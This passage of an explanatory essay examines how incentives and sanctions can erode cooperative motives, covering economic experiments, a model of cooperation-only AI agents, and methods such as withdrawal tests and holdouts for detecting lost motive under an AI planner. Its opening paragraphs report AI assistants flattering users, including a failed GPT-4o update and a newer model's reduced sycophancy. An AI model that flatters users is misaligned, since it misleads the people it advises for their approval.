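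Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users who asked for relationship advice half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved on topics that the new training had not targeted. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because much else changes between models. The test also used conversations in which older models had done badly, which could make a newer model look better by chance.

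OpenAI's changes are more about testing and how it uses feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the failed update, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when users like the model.

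The tests address the problem more directly than the new weighting does. Measuring long-term satisfaction would reveal advice that users come to regret, such as advice to send a message they later wish they hadn't sent. It could still miss a friendship that ended because neither person apologised, if the user still blamed the other person.

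## How incentives change shared norms and the mix of cooperators

An incentive can make a group less cooperative without changing what any member wants. It may lower people's expectations of each other, so conditional cooperators stop cooperating. It may also let selfish people earn more than cooperative ones, so cooperative people become rarer. Several small laboratory experiments support the first effect, while support for the second is mostly theoretical.

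### A sanction as news about other people

People may take a new penalty as a sign that others have been misbehaving. *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (van der Weele, 2007) models a government that knows how many citizens are selfish and how many are conditional cooperators, while each citizen knows only their own type.

Two strangers meet, and each cooperates or defects. In van der Weele's example, both get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The government can take a sanction *g* from anyone who defects. Without a sanction, a selfish person gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, and so cooperates only if *g* is at least 1. A conditional cooperator gets an extra 1 from mutual cooperation, and cooperates if

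*p* ≥ 1 − *g*

where *p* is the chance that the other person will cooperate. Under a sanction of 0.22, a conditional cooperator needs to be at least 78 percent confident.

Sanctions cost the government money, so it prefers a small one if that produces enough cooperation. Only a sanction of 1 is enough when selfish people are common, but a smaller one is enough when conditional cooperators are common, and the government can then tolerate a few defectors. Citizens understand this, so they learn something about their neighbours from the size of the sanction.

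Suppose that every possible mix of the two types is equally likely at first, and that the government uses the small sanction only if conditional cooperators are in the majority. The model then gives these beliefs:

| What a conditional cooperator has seen | Estimated chance that a stranger is also one |
|---|---|
| No policy yet | 67% |
| A sanction of 0.22 | 78% |
| A sanction of 1 | 33% |

The starting figure is above half because a conditional cooperator's own type is evidence that such people are common.

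Everyone cooperates under the sanction of 1, even though trust is at its lowest. If the government then cut the sanction to 0.22 and beliefs stayed the same, everyone would defect, because conditional cooperators would need to be 78 percent confident but would be only 33 percent confident.

Conditional cooperators have become less willing to cooperate without a large sanction, although they value cooperation as much as before. Evidence that fewer people are selfish than they thought could restore their willingness. In this model, however, their pessimism is justified, because the government uses the large sanction only when selfish people are common. The sanction reveals a problem that already existed.

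### Do people draw this conclusion?

*Sanctions that Signal* (Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, 2011) tested the idea with 243 participants in Siena, Italy. Participants played in pairs, and each chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each earned the lower of the two efforts, minus 0.85 for every unit of their own effort. High effort therefore paid off only if the partner also chose it, so players needed confidence in each other rather than generosity.

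They played twice without learning the result of the first round. Before the second round, some groups heard that the experimenters would deduct half a point for each unit of effort below 170. In other groups, a third player who had seen the first-round efforts could pay to impose the same sanction. This third player's earnings rose with the lower of the two players' efforts.

The sanction significantly raised effort among players who had started with fairly high effort when the experimenters imposed it, but had no detectable effect on them when the third player had chosen it. Players who had started with low effort responded about equally in both cases. This fits the theory, because they could assume that their own low effort had prompted the sanction and so learned nothing about their partner.

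Each group in these comparisons had at most 21 observations. The journal version, *Sanctions that signal* (2013), describes the effect of the third player's choice more cautiously, as a significant reduction in the sanction's power. Some players may also have resented the third player. Galbiati and colleagues think this less likely, because the third player wanted the same outcome as everyone else and the low-effort players, whom the sanction hurt most, did not retaliate.

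The players' pessimism seems to have been mistaken. The lower of the two first-round efforts averaged 135 in groups that the third player sanctioned and 138 in groups that they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Unlike the citizens in van der Weele's model, these players treated the decision to sanction as bad news even though it contained little or no information.

### Trust as a signal at work

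By the same logic, an employer's trust can be good news about how other workers behave. Sliwka (2006), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, modelled a workplace where some workers always treat the employer fairly, some are always selfish, and the rest are conformists, who act fairly if they believe that most of the workers with fixed habits do. The employer knows from experience which habit is more common and can either trust or control a new worker. If only employers who are confident that fairness is more common choose trust, conformists who see that choice infer that fairness is the norm.

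The signal works only if a pessimistic employer wouldn't want to fake it. Suppose a fair worker earns the employer 9 under control and 8 under trust, while a selfish worker earns 6 under control and nothing under trust. The employer does better with control for either kind of worker. Now suppose 60 percent of workers are conformists.

| Share of the other workers who are fair | Average profit from trust | Average profit from control |
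|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.36 | 6.96 |
| 20% | 5.44 | 6.24 |

The confident employer does better by trusting, because trust makes the conformists act fairly. The pessimistic employer would lose too much to the selfish workers by trusting them. With these invented profits, the signal works if conformists make up between 50 and 71 percent of workers. With fewer, even a confident employer would choose control. With more, even a pessimistic employer would choose trust, so conformists would learn nothing from it.

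Danilov and Sliwka (2013), in *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?*, tested whether contracts can signal social norms with 120 people in Cologne, paired as employer and worker. The employer offered either a fixed wage of €5 or a €5 bonus if a project succeeded. The worker chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of success. In half of the pairs, the employer first saw what ten earlier workers did. The worker knew this but did not see the figures.

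Under a fixed wage, average effort was 52.9 when the employer had this information and 35.4 otherwise. About a fifth of workers made almost no effort in either case, so the difference came from the rest. A third of workers with uninformed employers chose an effort between 3 and 34, but none of those with informed employers did. This is roughly what Sliwka's model predicts, since the signal should affect conformists but not committed selfish workers.

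Even so, the bonus remained more profitable, and only 6 percent of informed employers offered the fixed wage. Danilov and Sliwka also showed new workers real examples of past effort. Under a fixed wage, those who saw generous examples worked harder than those who saw selfish ones (37.4 versus 27.6), but the difference was only marginally significant.

They also repeated part of Kosfeld and Falk's control experiment to see whether the signal could do harm. When principals required a low minimum, agents gave an average of 16.2 if the principal knew how others had behaved and 22.2 if not. This is again only weak evidence. In these experiments, trust from an informed employer encouraged workers more clearly than control discouraged them.

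### When a sanction is good news

A sanction can also raise people's expectations of each other. In Siena, the experimenters' sanction made players somewhat more optimistic about their partner's effort, presumably because they expected the partner to respond to it. The Swiss students who complied more with a mild penalty they had voted for may have learned directly from the vote that most of the group approved of the rule. Players in Siena, by contrast, seemed to infer from the third player's choice what others had done.

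Votes outside the laboratory may convey both messages. Galbiati and colleagues point out that somebody has to put a penalty on the agenda, and that doing so may itself suggest that people have been misbehaving.

Even van der Weele's model has a version in which sanctions make citizens more optimistic about one another. If forcing everyone to cooperate costs more than their cooperation is worth, the government may leave a mostly selfish society alone and use sanctions only where there are enough conditional cooperators to respond. Citizens who see a sanction can then infer that they live among enough conditional cooperators.

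The message therefore depends on who chose the sanction, what they knew, and why they might have chosen otherwise. An AI planner that uses private records of everyone's behaviour to adjust a bonus is in a similar position to the third player in Siena. If it raises the bonus, conditional cooperators may infer that others have been contributing less. They could be wrong, because a learning system may change a bonus just to see how people respond. The experiments with AI planners were not designed to measure what people inferred from such changes.

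### Courts that enforce some contracts

Institutions also affect which kinds of people prosper. Bohnet, Frey and Huck studied this in *More Order with Less Law* (2001), using a game that resembles hiring a contractor. A client decides whether to hire the contractor, who, if hired, either does the job or cheats. If the contractor cheats, there is a fixed chance that a court compensates the client and charges the contractor.

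In their experiment, each player earned $1.50 if the contractor did the job and $0.50 if the client hired nobody. These are the average earnings when the contractor cheats:

| Chance that the court enforces the contract | Contractor who cheats | Client |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

At 90 percent, cheating doesn't pay, so honest and dishonest contractors behave alike. At 10 percent, cheating pays, but hiring a cheat leaves clients worse off than hiring nobody, so they hire only people who seem honest, and honest contractors get the work.

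Moderate enforcement is the worst case for honesty. Clients now do better with a cheat than with no contractor at all, so they stop caring whom they hire. Cheats still earn more than honest contractors ($1.85 versus $1.50), so honesty gradually disappears if more successful types become more common. With these payoffs, this happens whenever the chance of enforcement is between about 23 and 77 percent.

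Bohnet and colleagues ran the game with 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard. In five of the six sessions, players changed partners in each of nine rounds. Enforcement was weak, moderate or strong for three rounds and then weak for the last six, so the design resembles a withdrawal test. The published counts give the share of contracts that contractors honoured in those last six rounds:

| Enforcement in the first three rounds | Berkeley | Harvard |
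|---|---|---|
| Weak (10%) | 82% | 65% |
| Moderate (50%) | 32% | 88% |
| Strong (90%) | 52% | Not tested |

The Berkeley results fit the prediction well, but the Harvard results show the opposite pattern. Each figure comes from a single session of 20 to 34 students. Pooling the sessions, Bohnet and colleagues found that contractors were more likely to honour a contract the longer their group had played under weak enforcement, and less likely the longer it had played under moderate enforcement. But every group spent the last six rounds under weak enforcement, so this measure partly reflects experience with the game.

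The experiment also left out what protects honest people in the model, which is clients' ability to recognise them. Clients learned how contractors as a whole had behaved, but nothing about the one they were about to hire. In an appendix, Bohnet and colleagues show that if clients can't recognise honest contractors at all, even weak enforcement favours cheats. Yet honesty increased under weak enforcement, from 41 percent of contracts in the fourth round to 77 percent in the ninth.

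Contractors may have realised that clients stop hiring when cheating is common, but this can't fully explain their honesty, which was highest in the last round, when they had no future work to protect. In the one session where partners stayed together, cooperation fell to zero in the last round. The experiment therefore suggests that past enforcement can affect later honesty, but it is weak evidence that selection was the cause.

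### An AI that can only cooperate

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to people who let AI agents act for them. Each person chooses either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. Each can see which AI the other person uses, but not whether that person is selfish or a conditional cooperator.

They play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Ao and Wu's example, each earns *R* = 3 if both cooperate and *P* = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns *T* = 5 and the other earns *S* = 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth *b* = 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they cooperate only if the chance that the other person will do so is at least

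(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*) = (1 − 0) / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2

Selfish people always defect, so cooperation is possible only if at least half of the population are conditional cooperators. If conditional cooperators make up 40 percent, everyone defects and earns 1.

A moral AI solves this problem because its user can't defect, which makes it safe for other conditional cooperators to cooperate. When a conditional cooperator switches to one, they gain 5 if they meet another conditional cooperator who still uses an unconstrained AI, since they get 3 in earnings and 3 in satisfaction instead of 1. They lose 1 if they meet a selfish person. The switch is therefore worthwhile for some of them whenever their share of the population is above

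(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *S*) = 1/6

Selfish people never switch, because with an unconstrained AI they earn 5 from every moral AI user they meet. The model gives these results as the share of conditional cooperators falls:

| Conditional cooperators | People using moral AI | Average earnings of conditional cooperators | Earnings of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
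| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When conditional cooperators make up 40 percent of the population, both types earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI, but selfish people gain much more. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings slowly becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and fewer people want the moral AI. The conditional cooperators' share stops falling at one sixth, where nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects. Without the moral AI, everyone would have defected too, but conditional cooperators would still make up 40 percent of the population.

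This is a theoretical result about selection among people. Ao and Wu acknowledge that it does not show that any one person's motive weakens. The number of conditional cooperators falls, but each one values cooperation as much at the end as at the beginning.

The result also depends on how visible and reliable the AI is. If people could recognise a moral AI only half the time, the decline would stop at one third instead of one sixth, because the AI would be less useful and people would abandon it sooner. If its restriction failed 10 percent of the time, the decline would continue to about 15.5 percent, because the occasional freedom to defect would make the AI slightly more attractive to users.

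The decline may stop if people can refuse to deal with each other. Everyone, including selfish people, may then adopt the moral AI and turn away anyone who uses an unconstrained one. All of them earn 3, so selfish people have no advantage. But the model also allows other outcomes and doesn't determine which one a society would reach. If refusing a deal gives each person 0.5, for example, selfish people can still earn more, even when conditional cooperators are as few as one in twelve.

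A related model in Holdahl and Wu (2026), *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation*, supports the idea that separation can protect cooperators. In the model, an institution charges an entry fee or sells a costly label that only conditional cooperators find worth buying. Under some conditions, conditional cooperators then become more common.

Ao and Wu also assume that conditional cooperators respond to a moral AI as they would to a cooperative person. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review, suggests that people may expect machines to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. It cites an experiment in which bots won more cooperation than humans did, but lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with bots. An agent that openly represents a person might do better. If it didn't, fewer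 people would want a moral AI, and selfish people would have fewer of its users to exploit.

### How fast selection could act

Ao and Wu's model predicts the direction of the change but not how fast it happens. As an illustration, suppose each type's share of the population grows or shrinks in proportion to its earnings. The share of conditional cooperators would then fall from 40 percent to 29, 22, 18 and 17 percent over four steps.

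This assumes the game is people's only source of income. If everyone also earned 20 elsewhere, the first step would lower the share only from 40 to 39 percent. Selection would therefore be slow unless success in these interactions mattered a lot.

The length of a step depends on how types spread. If children take their preferences mainly from their parents, a step lasts a generation. Bohnet and colleagues describe people unconsciously taking on preferences that are common and successful around them, which could happen much faster. The "long run" in their experiment was nine rounds, or 45 minutes. The same students took part throughout, so any change came from how they behaved rather than from one kind of person replacing another.

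Selection could be fastest where people can easily join and leave, as blood donors can. If generous users leave an online service after it introduces a bonus, and people who care mainly about the money replace them, users' willingness to cooperate without the bonus could fall within months.

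## How to detect a loss of motive while measured cooperation holds steady

A planner's record of cooperation combines what people would do anyway with what the incentive gets them to do. In the model of a planner that keeps adjusting the incentive, cooperation stayed at 0.80 while the motive fell from 0.60 to 0.30. A longer record of cooperation would not have revealed the fall. To detect it, someone has to change the incentive for a random selection of people or measure something the incentive doesn't reward.

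Statistical analysis of existing records is a poor substitute for a randomized experiment. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Hearing more ads made people more likely to buy an ad-free subscription. But estimates made without using the random assignment suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions. A planner's records have a similar problem, because the planner chooses incentives in response to how people behave.

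### The price of cooperation

The planner's records contain one warning sign, the size of the incentive it needs to hold cooperation steady. In the model, the incentive per unit of cooperation rises from 0.50 to 1.25 in five periods. Anyone with access to the records can track this figure with almost no effort.

A rising price doesn't prove that the motive has weakened, because people may instead have become less responsive to the incentive. In the model, a planner that needs an incentive of 1.0 to keep cooperation at 0.80 could be in either of these situations:

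| Explanation | Motive | Effect of each unit of incentive | Cooperation at an incentive of 1.0 | Cooperation at an incentive of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The motive has weakened | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The incentive has lost its effect | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Cutting the incentive to 0.8 for a few randomly chosen people would tell the two apart. Drawing a line through the levels of cooperation at the original and reduced incentives, and extending it to an incentive of zero, gives an estimate of the motive.

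That estimate is wrong if the mere presence of an incentive does damage, because cooperation would then jump when the incentive reached zero. Testing several widely spaced levels, as Pandora did, would show whether the line curves, but not whether it jumps at zero.

Cooperation that needs only small incentives may still lack a healthy motive. In the simulated Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner's rewards and penalties shrank almost to nothing, yet cooperation collapsed when the researchers switched the planner off.

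### Taking the incentive away

A withdrawal test avoids guessing what happens at zero, and it works best when chance decides who loses the incentive.

One field example is Opower, a programme that mails more than six million American households reports comparing their energy use with that of others. After two years, the reports stopped for a random selection of households (Allcott and Rogers, 2012, *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*). The published version, *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014), found that the reports' effect on energy use then faded by only 10 to 20 percent a year. At that rate, between a third and three fifths of the effect would remain after five years.

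The effect had faded much faster between the first few reports, so a test that stopped the reports after a month or two might have missed most of the lasting change. A short test could miss a lasting loss in the same way. A withdrawal test should therefore keep the incentive in place for about as long as it would last in the setting the test is meant to represent, and only then remove it.

The timing of the measurement also matters, because a drop just after a reward ends may only mean that people want a rest. Goswami (2016), in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, had people choose 30 times between a short maths task and a video. The first 8 choices carried no reward, the next 10 paid some participants for choosing maths, and the last 12 again paid nothing. Just after the reward ended, the paid participants chose maths less often than the control group, but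 they soon returned to their starting level or above it.

Goswami concluded that participants wanted a break and had not lost interest. The dip was smaller when the task was easier, which fits this explanation. It was also smaller when the reward was larger, whereas marginal crowding out predicts a larger dip. A researcher who looked only at the first few unpaid choices would have reported crowding out.

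People may also be annoyed at losing money they had come to expect. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce tested for this in the cookie-tasting experiment by telling one group in advance when the pay would end.

Announcing the end date creates a different problem, because people can act early, as some Red Cross donors did. Suppose 100 people each donate once a month, and 20 of them make their June donation in May to catch an offer. There are 120 donations in May and 80 in June, so June alone looks like a 20 percent loss. But the two-month total is 200, the same as it would have been without the offer. Researchers should count the whole period, or study acts that people can't do early.

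### What Google learned about its users

Withdrawal tests can detect a loss of motive only after the incentive has ended. Google's search advertising team found a way to measure a similar change as it happened. The team wanted to know whether users gradually learn to ignore ads, which it called ads blindness, or to pay them more attention.

Online companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which randomly shows some users a new version, B, while others keep the old one, A. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running such a test for longer was not enough to measure slow changes in users. The immediate effect of B shifted with the season and with other updates, and even small shifts could hide the slow change.

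The team's first solution was a withdrawal test with a control group. After one group had used version A and the other version B for months, the team showed both groups the same version again. Any remaining difference had to come from what the users had experienced earlier. The team also compared the groups before the test began to check that they started out alike.

The second solution works without ending the test. Each day, Google randomly drew new users from a large pool that almost always saw A, and showed them B for only that day. These users and the long-term B group saw the same version, but only the long-term group had months of experience with it. The difference between the two groups showed how much that experience had changed people.

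An AI planner's owner could make the same comparison. By the third period of the model, the planner needs an incentive of 0.69 to keep long-standing users' cooperation at 0.80. People who normally receive no incentive would cooperate at about 0.95 if offered the same 0.69 for a day. The gap of 0.15 measures the motive that the long-standing users have lost.

The gap would overstate the loss if people respond strongly to a bonus just because it is new. Giving the occasional users a few practice days first would reduce this error, though too many practice days would turn them into long-standing users.

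Google's studies usually lasted about three months. Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business.

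One weakness is that Google tracked people through cookies, small files that browsers store and users can delete, so the people it could follow for months may have been unusual. The researchers thought this was unlikely to explain their results, because ad quality predicted the changes and there was no obvious reason it would also predict who kept their cookies. Learning to ignore ads is also not a loss of motive in the sense used here, so the study is relevant only for its method.

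### A group that never gets the incentive

Both of Google's comparisons need a group with little or no exposure to the new version, which online platforms call a holdout. The holdout shows how behaviour would have developed without the new version. This matters when cooperation would have grown anyway, as it did among the Swiss student pairs who never had incentives.

A holdout has to keep receiving comparable newcomers. Pandora assigned new listeners with the same random formula it used for existing ones. The holdout also has to run long enough for slow effects to appear. Goli and colleagues found that listeners' response to advertising was three times larger over the full experiment than a one-month test would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening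 took more than a year to stabilise.

Sometimes an effect changes in direction as well as size over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports examples collected at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In one, Facebook stopped applying some quality rules, including one against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random set of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

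Most participants at the workshop thought such reversals were rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the results at two weeks and at two months led to the same decision 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that short tests usually predict activity over the following weeks. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the tests measured behaviour while the change was still in force, and two months is much shorter than Pandora's listeners took to adjust. Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive.

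A long holdout can also show no effect. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared Facebook users who see ads with a group that Facebook has kept free of them. According to the working-paper version, that group is a random 0.5 percent of users. After nine years, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued Facebook. With 53,083 people in the study, the result leaves room only for a fairly small effect.

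None of these holdouts separates the effect of a planner's incentive from the effect of constantly adjusting it. A good way to test a planner that keeps learning is to freeze it for one group, as Netflix did with its recommendation system for 60 days in early 2025. Some of the 8.5 million subscribers in the experiment had the frozen system while others got every update. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) found that the updates made people watch more and rely more on recommendations. The study doesn't show whether people became less able or willing to choose for themselves.

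A holdout can fail to detect crowding out if the incentive weakens a shared norm. People in the holdout may become less cooperative because they deal with people who have the incentive. Cooperation then falls in both groups, and comparing them doesn't reveal the loss. Assigning the incentive to whole communities instead of individuals reduces this problem.

The other weakness is that people leave. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users cooperate without a bonus, and a bonus drives away 200 of those 600. When the bonus ends, 400 of the remaining 800 users cooperate. The rate has fallen from 60 to 50 percent, although nobody's motive has changed. Records from before the bonus would show this, because the 800 who stayed cooperated at 50 percent then too.

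Departures can also hide harm. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026) warn that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term while reducing total value because users leave. Researchers should therefore follow everyone originally assigned to a test and report departures separately.

### Similar acts that nobody rewards

Another approach is to leave the incentive in place and look for damage in behavior it doesn't reward. A planner who pays people to contribute to a fund could record how often they answer newcomers' questions, which earns them nothing. If the incentive has weakened their concern for the group, they should help less. The Swedish study included a similar check, of whether paying for vaccination affected blood donation.

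The main risk in using unpaid helping to measure motive is that it competes with the paid act for time. Someone with five free hours a week might spend three on paid contributions and two on helping, then switch to four and one when the pay goes up. Helping falls by half, though the person cares as much as ever. An unpaid act that takes almost no time or money is a better measure. Tiredness from one act can also affect others, which is why Goswami's last experiment replaced the maths task with a spelling task once the reward had ended.

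If unpaid acts hold steady, that is only weak evidence that the motive is intact, because a person may lose interest in the paid act alone.

The planner also must not be scored on the unpaid act, because it could then learn to raise that act directly. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of this problem. A company notices that users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

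### Asking people, and paying them to answer carefully

Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they feel a duty to cooperate. The answers are easy to collect, but people may not know their own motives, or may describe the ones they would like to have.

Norms are easier to ask about because people share them. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) describe a situation to respondents and list everything a person could do in it. Respondents rate each act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and earn money for matching other people's ratings. They therefore do best by reporting what they think others consider appropriate, rather than their own opinions.

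Krupka and Weber then use the ratings to predict behaviour. In simplified form, the value of an act to a person is

value = money + *γ* × *N*

where *N* is the act's rating, from −1 to 1, and *γ* is how much the person cares about norms. The researchers tested this with games in which one person divides money with another who has no say. People were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate, and this amount was fairly constant across experiments.

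The formula distinguishes a weaker norm from a drop in *γ*, how much people care about norms. In an invented example, a person can keep $10, rated −0.8, or keep $5 and give $5 away, rated 0.8. The difference in rating is 1.6, so the person shares if 1.6 × *γ* is more than 5, which means *γ* must be above about 3.1. If the rating for keeping everything rises to −0.2 after months of incentives, the difference falls to 1, and *γ* must be above 5. People with a *γ* of 4 then stop sharing, although they care about norms as much as before. If sharing fell after the incentive ended but the ratings had not changed, a weaker norm would not be the cause.

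People outside the incentive can do the rating. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, obtained similar ratings from people dividing the money, people receiving it and people with no stake in it. A planner's owner could therefore avoid reminding participants of the norm during a test by asking onlookers from the same community instead.

These ratings cover what people ought to do, but conditional cooperators respond to what they expect others to do. A test needs a separate question about those expectations, such as how many people will contribute, with a small prize for accurate predictions. The ratings may also lag behind a change in norms, because respondents earn money for agreeing with each other, even on an outdated norm.

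### How many people a test needs

Suppose 60 percent of people cooperate in a group that never had an incentive, and researchers want to detect a fall to 50 percent among people who have just lost one. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people needed in each arm, meaning each group under comparison, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

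where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of cooperation. The first bracket comes from the significance level and the 80 percent chance. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per arm.

This assumes that each person acts independently, but people who play together influence each other. The correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the size of a group and *ρ* is the correlation between members' behaviour. For groups of four with a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so each arm needs 616 people, or 154 groups.

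| Fall to detect | People per arm, acting alone | Groups of four per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 95 | 38 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 154 |
| 60% to 55% | About 1,530 | About 612 |

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) first described the shared-pool experiment, which had 40 groups of four in each arm. That was enough to detect the large differences between planners. A withdrawal test of the same size would have less than one chance in three of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent.

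Small tests also produce unreliable positive results. Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian that when a consortium repeated published psychology studies with larger samples, only 36 in 100 replicated. Averaging several decisions by each person would reduce the sample size needed. A stronger correlation within groups would increase it, and if that correlation (*ρ*) were 0.5, each arm would need 241 groups.

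### A test for an AI planner

Suppose an AI planner sets bonuses for groups of four on an online platform. Each week, every member receives 10 coins and must decide that week how many to keep as cash and how many to pay into a fund, so they can't shift contributions between weeks. The fund grows by 60 percent and pays out equally to all four. Each coin paid in returns only 0.4 coins to the giver, so selfish members pay nothing unless there is a bonus. A member who pays in at least half of their coins counts as cooperating.

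| Arm | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–30 | Weeks 31–42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No bonus | No bonus | No bonus |
| Fixed | No bonus | The planner's first bonus, unchanged | No bonus |
| Adjusted | No bonus | The planner adjusts the bonus | No bonus |

The test would run as follows:

1. Assign 193 groups to each arm at random, about 2,300 people in all. This leaves 154 groups per arm even if one in five breaks up.
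2. Tell every group its schedule at the start, so that the end of the bonus disappoints nobody.
3. Use several separately trained planners in the adjusted arm. With only one, its peculiarities would affect every group. If groups under the same planner behave alike, the test needs more groups.
4. Keep the surveys and everything from weeks 31–42 out of the planners' training data and scores.
5. During weeks 5–30, track the bonus per unit of cooperation, and lower the bonus slightly for a few extra groups to see whether the motive or the response to the bonus has changed.
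6. In weeks 4, 30 and 42, pay onlookers to rate how appropriate it is to keep all the coins, and to predict how many members will contribute.
7. Compare cooperation in week 36, a date chosen in advance. By then, any wish for a rest should have passed.

The owner should also decide in advance how large a loss would matter. If the limit is 10 percentage points, the difference between the adjusted arm and the never arm could lead to these conclusions:

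| Cooperation in the adjusted arm, compared with never | Range the true difference probably lies in | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points lower | 15 lower to 1 lower | The planner reduced unpaid cooperation |
| 4 points lower | 11 lower to 3 higher | Undecided |
| The same | 7 lower to 7 higher | No loss as large as 10 points |

If cooperation is lower in the adjusted arm than in the fixed arm, the adjustments did harm, perhaps because they led to larger bonuses. Ending the bonus in week 17 for some additional groups would show whether the damage accumulates, as the model's spiral requires.

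People who leave could still distort the comparison. Researchers should run the analysis twice, once counting these people as having stopped cooperating and once assuming they kept behaving as they did in week 4. A firm conclusion should hold in both cases.

The result in the last row of the table would count against erosion if the bonus per unit of cooperation also didn't rise and norm ratings didn't fall. An insignificant difference alone would not be enough, because the difference in the middle row is also insignificant. The owner would need about 600 groups per arm to rule out a loss of 5 points instead of 10, and would have to run the bonus for years to rule out a loss that takes years to develop.

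## Incentive designs that preserve or strengthen motives

A test that runs for months or years is expensive, so a planner's owner also needs to know beforehand which incentives are least likely to do harm. The evidence is strongest for penalties that the people subject to them have voted for. Explaining an incentive's moral purpose also seems to help, provided that someone enforces the incentive. Designers can also restrict the planner itself, but researchers have tested such restrictions only in simulations, if at all.

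### A fine with a stated purpose

Explaining the purpose of a fine can show people that the act is wrong and that the fine isn't just a price for doing it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast Ireland's levy on plastic shopping bags with the Haifa day-care fine, which was introduced without any justification.

In March 2002, Irish shops had to start charging 15 cent for plastic bags they had given away. The government spent €358,000 on a campaign about litter and put the revenue into an environmental fund (Anastasio and Nix, *Plastic Bag Levy in Ireland*). Use fell almost at once from an estimated 328 bags per person a year to 21 (Cork City Council, *Plastic Bag Levy*). A year later, 91 percent of people surveyed supported the levy. Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007), in *The most popular tax in Europe?*, attribute this support partly to long consultation with shops and the public.

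Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think the levy strengthened people's social motives. They cite the campaign, and also note that a shopper chooses a bag deliberately and in public, whereas a parent may be late by accident and unseen by most other parents.

However, price alone could explain most of the fall. In a 1999 survey of about 1,000 Irish consumers, only 8 percent were willing to pay more than about 7.6 cent for a bag, which is half the levy. If the other 92 percent meant what they said, they would have stopped taking bags even without the campaign. Some shoppers also switched to other plastic. A maker of bin liners reported much higher sales after the levy, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2005).

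Ireland has never removed the levy, so nobody knows what shoppers would do without it. Use rose slowly to 31 bags per person in 2006, and the government raised the charge to 22 cent the next year. The rate is still 22 cent, according to Revenue's *Plastic bag environmental levy*, although inflation has reduced its real value. Yet annual bag sales have fallen from a peak of more than 130 million to 8.3 million in 2022, according to gov.ie's *Plastic Bags*. A stronger norm could explain this, but so could habit and the spread of reusable bags.

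An experiment in Colombia shows how a rule can lose its effect when enforcement is weak. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) had 112 villagers play a game in groups of eight. Each villager chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, which earned money but polluted the water everyone used. The group did best if everyone chose 1 month, while purely selfish players would all have chosen 6.

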